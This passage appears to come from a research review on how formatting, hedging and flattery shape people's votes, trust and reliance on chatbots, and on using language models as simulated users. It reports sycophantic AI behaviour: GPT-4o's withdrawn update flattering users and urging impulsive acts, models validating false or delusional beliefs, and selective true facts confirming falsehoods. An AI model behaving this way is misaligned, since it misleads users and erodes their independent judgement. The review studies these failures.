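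The size of the estimate depends on which other variables the statistical model includes. The table gives the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation, and every column adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
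| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

Answers with lists tend to be long and to contain bold text, so if a statistical model includes only one of these features, its estimated effect also reflects the influence of the others. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words in a stretch of 50 words, is nearly unrelated to length, and its estimate held up best in further checks.

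The adjustment changes rankings substantially. Compar:IA applies a style control to its public leaderboard by default. In the 27 July 2026 rankings, this control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With all features in the model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 3.1 per cent higher odds when they voted after several. The corresponding figures for variety of vocabulary were 16.2 and 13.7 per cent. The drop for bold text would be expected if a surface cue loses influence as people learn more about a chatbot. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continue may have different questions or more patience, so Zilinskas and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive.

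### Why an adjusted coefficient is still not an effect

Suppose a chatbot understands half of the questions people ask it. It bolds its key points in 80 per cent of its answers to those questions and 20 per cent of its answers to the rest. Readers like 70 per cent of the answers where it understood the question and 40 per cent of the others, and they ignore bold text.

| | Share from questions it understood | Share readers like |
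|---|---|---|
| Answers with bold text | 80% | 64% |
| Answers without bold text | 20% | 46% |

Bold text has no effect on these invented readers, yet they like bold answers 18 percentage points more often. Adjusting for which chatbot wrote each answer would not help, because the same chatbot wrote them all. A researcher would have to measure whether the chatbot understood the question, and arena data don't include that.

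Adjusting for more features can also overcorrect. A long answer may be long because it covers more of what the user asked, in which case controlling for length removes part of the quality that people were voting for. The regression can't show whether presentation sways users or whether better chatbots present their answers more clearly.

Zilinskas and colleagues examined whether the effect of formatting on votes is purely a bias by comparing the rankings with capability tests that involve no voting. If it were, removing the influence of formatting should bring the ranking closer to those tests, but it did not. The correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 for the one adjusted for formatting. The adjusted ranking also correlated less with the other six tests, though none of these differences was clearly larger than chance. This doesn't prove that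 the raw votes are fairer, because tests of mathematics and science may be a poor guide to whether an answer helped someone. Settling the question would require varying the formatting while holding the content fixed, as the experiments with matched rewrites do for confidence and detail.

### Length and formatting in other ratings

Estimates for the same feature also differ between arenas. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots. The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve them before a second round. The coefficients below are changes in log odds per standard deviation, with 95 per cent intervals, beside the 2024 values from the operators of Chatbot Arena.

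| Feature | First round | Second round | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

A coefficient of 0.39 means 48 per cent higher odds. These features are on a different scale from Compar:IA's, so the effect sizes can't be compared between the two studies. Bold text, the most stable formatting feature in the French votes, had no association in the second round here. The first set of estimates is based on only 795 votes and the second on 1,096, so much of the change between them could be chance.

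The longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive raw votes in the first round. Its share was 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. One agent responded to the feedback by lengthening its chatbot's typical answer from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508, and the chatbot's rating rose by more than any other's, even after controlling for style. Some of that gain probably came from the answers now being complete.

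In the PRISM dataset, people said which qualities they cared about in an answer, then scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Up to four models had answered each person's opening message, so the researchers could compare answers to the same request. For each quality in the survey, they built a text proxy, a feature that a computer could calculate, such as similarity to the user's message for helpfulness. They also included features the survey had not asked about.

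| Feature of the answer | In the survey of priorities? | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as a proxy for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as a proxy for good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | Yes, as a proxy for safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

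The features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. That doesn't mean people misjudged what they want, since they perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and many answers were short enough (the median was 57 words) for extra words to be useful. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, in which longer explanations made people more confident.

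People's stated priorities predicted their ratings only when the researchers measured each quality by how other participants perceived it. Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others had perceived as strong on it, but they gave no detectably greater weight to its text proxy. Requests in participants' own words were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

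When people later rated two answers from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points. Either some unmeasured quality had inflated the first figure, or length matters less once a conversation is under way, as seemed to be the case for bold text in the French arena.

The penalty for refusals agrees with Nahar and colleagues' experiment, in which refusals were the least satisfying replies. The result for caveats is harder to reconcile with experiments in which hedging lowered confidence in the answer. However, the phrases Chen and colleagues counted are mostly warnings and caveats, and people may read "consult a doctor" as routine but "I'm not sure" as an admission of uncertainty.

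None of these features is flattery. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, came closer to measuring it by scoring the PRISM answers for qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Reasoned and nuanced language had a coefficient of 1.22 in predicting ratings and compassion only 0.18, so a kind tone seems to have added little. Their regression did not control for length, though, and reasoned answers are likely to be longer. Chatbot Arena's operators, now called Arena, have since added emoji and five levels of sentiment to their style controls, but an answer can have a very positive tone without praising the user.

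### Agreement in preference data

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, so a chatbot could learn to be sycophantic if people tend to choose answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. It used a regression on features of the answers to predict people's choices in a dataset that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had gathered to train helpful models. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large model trained for the purpose. With other features equal, people "somewhat" favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful ones.

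The 2023 analysis did not separate cases where the user's beliefs were right, and matching them was appropriate, from cases where they were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so for three collections. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user and labelled whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then took the share of choices that favored the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share that favored the less agreeable one.

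| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The bottom row is a reason for caution, because in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public voted on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Cheng and colleagues found that approval raised trust in such conversations. Raters for the Community Alignment data, who were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, leaned slightly against agreement. The gaps are also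 not adjusted for the length of the answer or for which model wrote it.

### What users write next

Votes and scores record which answer people liked. To study reliance, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what people wrote after an answer. They took 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of several chatbots published, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. A language model sorted the users' messages.

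| Label | What the user does | Invented reply to "Your shares are 25 per cent down" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without visibly questioning the answer | "OK, should I sell them?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, without offering another answer | "Are you sure? How did you get that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes a different one | "No, a 50 per cent rise cancels a 50 per cent fall." |
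| Not qualifying | Replies to something that wasn't a checkable claim, or changes the subject | "Write me a poem about money." |

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the 368,644 qualifying pairs, or about 22 per cent of all pairs. In a sample of the language model's labels, a human coder agreed with 89 per cent of the "checking" labels and 92 per cent of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

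Biswas and Lin then compared answers that expressed uncertainty with answers that did not, adjusting for subject, the user's aim, position in the conversation, answer length and model. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after an uncertain answer, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 20 users checked a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check an uncertain answer for every 100 who accepted it.

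The direction agrees with the experiments, but the difference is much smaller. In Kim and colleagues' study, people drew on their own web search about 1.5 times as often after a first-person hedge. The gap may arise partly because the two studies count different things, since chat records don't show users' web searches. Kim and colleagues' participants also knew that they had to give a final answer, which may have made them more likely to check. In everyday use, hedges may be too common to stand out. In ShareChat, 62 per cent of the answers from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, contained wording from the researchers' lists of uncertain language. Even the 1.10 may not be the effect of the hedge, because models probably hedge more on difficult questions, and people may query those answers whatever the wording.

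Refusals had a stronger association, with ratios of 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging. Users also checked and challenged answers with a written web address more often than answers without one, with ratios of 1.73 and 1.86. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust a little. Both findings can be true, because users may ask for sources mainly when they already intend to check. Only 1.3 per cent of qualifying answers contained a web address. About 32 per cent used wording such as "research shows" or "experts say", though perhaps a third of those matches were false positives.

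The answer's features predicted the user's next message poorly, and the subject and stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better. Habit, or something like it, mattered more. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split in their experiment between people who always checked and people who never did.

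Biswas and Lin found that users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely than others to question the next. When they compared replies only within the same conversation, the difference was −2.9 points, though it was slightly positive in longer conversations. Most of the original association arose because some conversations contain far more questioning than others, and questioning one answer did little to prompt more.

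Chat records have gaps that no statistical adjustment can fill:

- Biswas and Lin had no record of which answers were right. Without that, they could not calculate discrimination or tell justified acceptance from over-reliance.
- A user who checks an answer on another website and then carries on looks the same as one who believed it at once.
- People who left after an answer, whether satisfied or disgusted, sent no next message, so they are missing from the analysis.
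- Those who publish their conversations may choose amusing or impressive ones.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies can see more than outside researchers and can also run experiments on their own users. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test that the company ran before releasing an update to GPT-4o, which did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model.

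The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

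OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

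The A/B test was the only design in this section that could show cause and effect, and it apparently measured correctly whether people liked the new version at first. OpenAI's tests did not measure whether the new version misled them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. First impressions were also a poor guide in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warmth.

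OpenAI's result also conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was more sycophantic than the default. The results may differ because OpenAI's users discussed their own problems, while the experiment set tasks such as choosing investments, and because the update changed more than flattery. The update's level of flattery may also have been close to what users like most at first, but more than they like after a few days. OpenAI published no figures from its test, so nobody outside the company can say how much users preferred the new version.

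The changes to memory may have contributed. OpenAI reported that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the question. A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Most of the experiments on flattery used chatbots that had no prior information about the user, so they may understate how sycophantic a personalised assistant is.

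### How users say they spot flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. They read through them for recurring themes and found that users described four ways of detecting sycophancy:

- noticing stock praise, such as an answer that opens with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" whatever the question
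- submitting work or plans that they knew to be flawed and seeing whether the chatbot objected
- putting the same question to another chatbot, a search engine or a book
- catching the chatbot giving opposite answers when they worded a question differently

Several of these users' methods are informal versions of what researchers do. Some users posed as a different person to see whether the verdict changed, much as Isley and colleagues present a conflict from the user's side and then from a neutral one. A start-up founder ran a test with known answers by deliberately proposing weak business ideas, and got approval for all of them. Most of these methods take effort or knowledge, and users without either still get the stock praise.

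Many posters described losing patience with the chatbot or trusting it less. This supports Sun and Wang's finding that praise combined with agreement made a chatbot seem less authentic. Others, particularly people who wrote about trauma, poor mental health or isolation, valued the affirmation as emotional support. Both reactions could be common, and an average effect of flattery on trust would describe neither group.

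The forum posts can't show how often people notice flattery, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for words related to it. Someone who took the praise at face value had no reason to write a complaint. Their estimate that about 9 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern is based on word counts and describes people who had already raised the subject.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

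Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for problems that users might have missed and so not complained about. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used automated tools that kept the text private to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing complete messages to a lover that the user sends word for word.

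Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. By contrast, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which studied people already in delusional spirals, reports that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to them, for example by calling a remark the kind of thing that becomes a multibillion-dollar idea. These records are not evidence about ordinary use, but an average over all conversations can hide what happens to such people.

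To find out how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was similar across topics. This fits the experiments in which people trusted an approving adviser more, as well as OpenAI's experience with its own ratings.

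When transcripts contained signs that users had acted on a judgement or message that was not their own, the share of thumbs-up fell well below the average, and many of these users expressed regret. When transcripts contained signs that users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above the average. Unlike people who regret a message, people who hold a false belief usually don't know that something went wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, too, trust fell sharply only after people learned that an answer had been wrong.

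These findings are associations and have the same limits as the arena votes. Users rated whole conversations, and only some users leave ratings. The ratings don't show how the same person would have rated a less accommodating reply. For example, someone in distress might be grateful to any chatbot that listened.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would push a model towards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. The selected replies were not clearly more or less disempowering than the average reply. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings might give a worse result, since users rated the risky conversations more favourably.

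## Simulated users in place of people

Records of real conversations are plentiful, but researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of one cue, and experiments that can isolate it need many participants. If a computer could simulate users, researchers could test all 1,024 combinations of ten two-option properties almost for free. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave each of three language models 2,700 variations of a reliance task, and the processing took only minutes.

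Researchers can simulate users with mathematical models or language models. A mathematical model represents the user as a rule for revising beliefs, so researchers can inspect every step and see what follows from a set of assumptions. A language model acting as a participant receives the same material a person would and writes answers, but nobody specified how it should reach them.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

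In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their user is Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

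1. The user voices an opinion. If she thinks it 70 per cent likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary.
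4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

An alarming claim is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (60 per cent) as if they are safe (40 per cent), so it multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such claim raises her odds from 1:1 (50 per cent) to 1.5:1 (60 per cent), and a second raises them to 2.25:1 (69 per cent). A reassuring claim divides the odds by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic" spiral once the user is at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more alarming claims than reassuring ones.

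An impartial chatbot makes alarming claims 40 per cent of the time whatever the user thinks, so fewer than one user in a hundred would ever reach that point. A sycophantic chatbot becomes more likely to make another alarming claim as the user's belief grows, as these figures calculated from the model's settings show.

| User's belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial | Sycophantic in half of its replies | Always sycophantic | Always sycophantic but truthful |
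|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 90% | 59% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The share of users who spiralled rose from almost none with the impartial chatbot to half with the fully sycophantic one, and was clearly above the impartial rate even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, so sycophancy did more harm than false statements alone.

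The last column of the table shows why a ban on false statements doesn't solve the problem. When the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, at least one supports the false belief 64 per cent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that says only true things can therefore often support a user's false belief by choosing which fact to mention.

A second version of the user suspects flattery and estimates how often the chatbot flatters, which is the closest the model comes to representing trust. These users spiralled much less often. Their risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, but it declined once the share reached about 60 per cent, because users could detect heavy flattery. Carro's participants also turned against a chatbot that agreed with everything. For suspicious users, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was more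 dangerous than one that invented claims, probably because selective facts show fewer signs of bias.

The simulations show that, under their assumptions, sycophancy is enough to make a user spiral, even one who is neither lazy nor irrational. The simulated user discusses one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds, has no other source, and knows exactly how much weight each fact deserves. The figure of one half is not a forecast, because Chandra and colleagues chose the numerical settings arbitrarily. They report that other values change the rates but not the overall pattern. They also describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but real people can ask a friend or close the window, which this user can't. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a one-sided chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

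*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes how Gallacher extended the model so that the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted a similar model to real chat logs in which people expressed delusions. The model fitted significantly better when chatbots' messages could influence users than when influence ran only from users to chatbots. The logs come from people who had already developed such beliefs, so they can't show how often a spiral begins.

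### More certain but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start from a milder kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot produces examples as if the user's stated view were correct, rather than picking the most flattering evidence, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world.

Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure of a false claim, and evidence has the same 60–40 strength as before. The chatbot's example will support the claim 54 per cent of the time, raising the user's belief to 78 per cent, and oppose it 46 per cent of the time, lowering the belief to 61 per cent. The average belief is therefore still 70 per cent (0.54 × 78 + 0.46 × 61). An impartial source would lower the average to 68 per cent with one example and towards zero with many. Batista and Griffiths prove that the chatbot's examples leave the average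 unchanged in general, so a population of such users learns nothing on average. But each individual keeps receiving examples that fit the view they voiced, and becomes surer of it.

In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule.

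| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm guesses, as the analysis predicted. A fifth version was told to praise people's thinking, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. The praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

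The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5 points, and most of the confidence gap in the table comes from random sequences that showed people their guesses were wrong. More people in the random group also left before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the confirming group), which may have made its results look better than they were. The analysis predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. Batista and Griffiths also measured confidence in the guess, not trust in the chatbot.

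### Language models as participants

The strongest case for using language models as participants is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans might under each condition, then compared the average answers between conditions to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

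Memorised results don't explain this success. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, though it was low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. Further training can also improve a model's predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a small open model on responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had not seen were then 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than before.

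Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still be far off, because correlation ignores scale. If the true effects of three cues are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is four times the true effect. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the 70-experiment study overestimated effects, as did Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, where the correlation was about 0.5.

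Cui and colleagues' simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated result would be almost worthless as evidence, because it would occur about as often whether or not the effect existed in people. The original studies may have been too small to detect some real effects, but that probably doesn't explain most of their null results.

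Simulations reproduce interactions less well than main effects, and interactions matter most when cues compete. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects in Cui and colleagues' work but only 47 per cent of interactions. A simulation could therefore correctly predict that praise and sources each raise trust, yet miss that praise no longer does so once sources are present.

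Asking a model to predict an experiment's result is also different from having it play the participants. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) tested both approaches on 30 scenarios based on classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction of the effect right when it predicted the result directly, and 0.453 when it played participants who interacted with one another. Textbook accounts of the experiments may have helped the predictions. A model that makes a plausible prediction about how flattery affects trust may still simulate users who respond differently.

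### The reliance game with simulated players

Wang and Hu tested reliance directly by having language models play the trivia game from Zhou and colleagues' *REL-A.I.* The models again saw only the opening words of each reply. The original study published 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty. Wang and Hu asked some small models for repeated decisions. For larger models, they measured the probability assigned to the "rely" option, averaged over both orders of the options. The table shows rates averaged over the five subjects.

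| Opening words | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Moderately sure ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Unsure ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 0.3% | 77% |

All three models relied less on unsure answers, as people did, but the drop was much smaller than in people. Reliance fell by 77 points among people when openings went from certain to unsure, and by 32 in Mistral Small. That model came closest to the human rates overall, but still differed from them by 22.5 points on average. Simulation understated the effect here but tended to exaggerate effects in the survey experiments, so researchers can't correct simulated effects by shrinking them all.

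The simulated users erred in the other direction on differences between subjects, which they exaggerated. People relied on certain-sounding answers about 7 points more often in mathematics than in law, while the gap for Qwen 72B was 53 points. Yet this model put the 15 rates in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.87), so a researcher who looked only at the ranking would have thought it a good substitute for people.

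In the simulation, Mistral Small's estimates of the subject differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that assuming the subject made no difference would give a smaller error, 4.6 points, and that a second human study of the same size would be off by about 3.5 points through chance alone.

The 3.5 comes from a calculation that treats every choice as independent, not from repeating the experiment. The differences between subjects are also small among people, and only 8 of the 30 comparisons clearly differ from zero, so they are hard for simulated users to reproduce. The effect of hedging is large and easy to detect, but all the larger models missed it by more than 40 points. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better.

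### When the treatment changes the participant

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify a problem that a more capable model may not solve. In a real experiment, participants' traits and habits are set before the treatment begins. A simulated participant is usually described in a line or two, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. The model may play this man as a serious athlete if a health coach talks to him in technical terms, but as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks in general terms. The two conditions then differ in their participants as well as in their treatment.

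Lin and colleagues express this as a difference in weights. Let *x* stand for the unstated traits of a participant. A real experiment estimates

effect = Σ p(*x*) × [rating of *x* with treatment − rating of *x* without]

while a simulation estimates

effect = Σ p(*x* | treatment) × rating of *x* with treatment − Σ p(*x* | no treatment) × rating of *x* without

In a hypothetical example, trusting people rate a chatbot 5 out of 7 and sceptical people rate it 3, whether or not it hedges, so hedging has no effect on trust. If the model simulating users plays a trusting person half of the time after a plain answer but only 30 per cent of the time after a hedged one, the average ratings will be 4.0 and 3.6, and hedging will appear to lower trust by 0.4 points. Flattery could easily cause the same problem, because a model that reads "you clearly have a head for investing" may start to play an experienced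 investor.

Lin and colleagues test for this by asking simulated participants about things the treatment can't change, such as their race, citizenship or political party. In their experiments, a chatbot praised or criticized a book or a film, or a leading statement came before a survey question. Answers about fixed traits often differed between conditions, so the treatment had changed who was being simulated. This drift was slight in the two weakest models in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues expected this because they attribute drift to a model's skill at inferring what fits the context. If they are right, better models could drift more.

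Adding region, income, education and marital status to the simulated users' descriptions sometimes increased the drift, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. As the drift shrank, the estimated effects changed and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues compared simulated groups only with each other, not with people, so they show that the original estimates were unreliable but not that the adjusted ones are correct.

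Other evidence also suggests that giving a model a fuller description of the person it simulates does not reliably make it more accurate. When Wang and Hu gave Phi 3.5 mini a range of personas, its error in overall reliance fell from 38 to 20 points, but its error in the subject differences rose from 10 to 17. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 human studies for ten models. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised its agreement with human findings from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual judgement but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games. No combination of model and description scored above 0.3 for matching effect sizes, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

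### Simulated choices between profiles

Conjoint experiments vary many cues at once, which makes them the obvious use for simulated participants. Hung and colleagues repeated six published experiments, covering 13 set-ups, with five language models. Each simulated participant had the demographic details of a real one and usually saw the same pairs of profiles.

The models matched how often people chose each feature in all 13 set-ups. They often got the direction of a feature's average marginal component effect right, but were much worse at estimating its size. Their typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, which is about the median effect in well-known conjoint studies. No model predicted individual choices well, and estimates of effects within subgroups were less accurate than estimates of the averages. A simulated conjoint study of chatbots might therefore correctly report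 that sources help but misjudge how much they help compared with praise.

Changing the model often altered the estimates by more than sampling error would. Researchers can therefore pick, knowingly or not, the set-up that gives the answer they expect. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) found that correlations with the human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 defensible ways of simulating one published survey analysis. Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models because of their cost, but they also chose published studies that may have been in the models' training data, which may make the method look more accurate than it is.

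### Simulated users who argue

Developers also test chatbots for sycophancy by having simulated users dispute an answer and seeing whether the chatbot gives way. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined whether simulated users dispute the same things as people. Huang took replies from public ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot either challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and compared the user's actual next message with a simulator's. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back.

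| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users objected more when the chatbot disagreed with them, but Luna objected equally often whether it agreed or disagreed, because Luna responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that was wrong, Luna pushed back 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real users. In one conversation about black holes, the real user repeated a mistaken argument after the chatbot agreed with it, while Luna corrected the mistake it was supposed to believe.

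This matters a lot for research on agreement, where the danger is that users won't notice a mistake. A simulated investor that can calculate that the shares are down 25 per cent won't believe a chatbot that says they are back where they started. Showing Luna real examples didn't help. Telling it to use only what the user had shown made it less likely to correct its own side, though it still disputed challenges it judged wrong.

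Opus came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements but objected far too often, so each simulator needs its own check. Huang ran Opus on only 200 conversations. Language models did all the labelling, and the study did not assign the chatbot's replies at random, so users who received challenges may have differed from those who received endorsements.

### What validation would have to show

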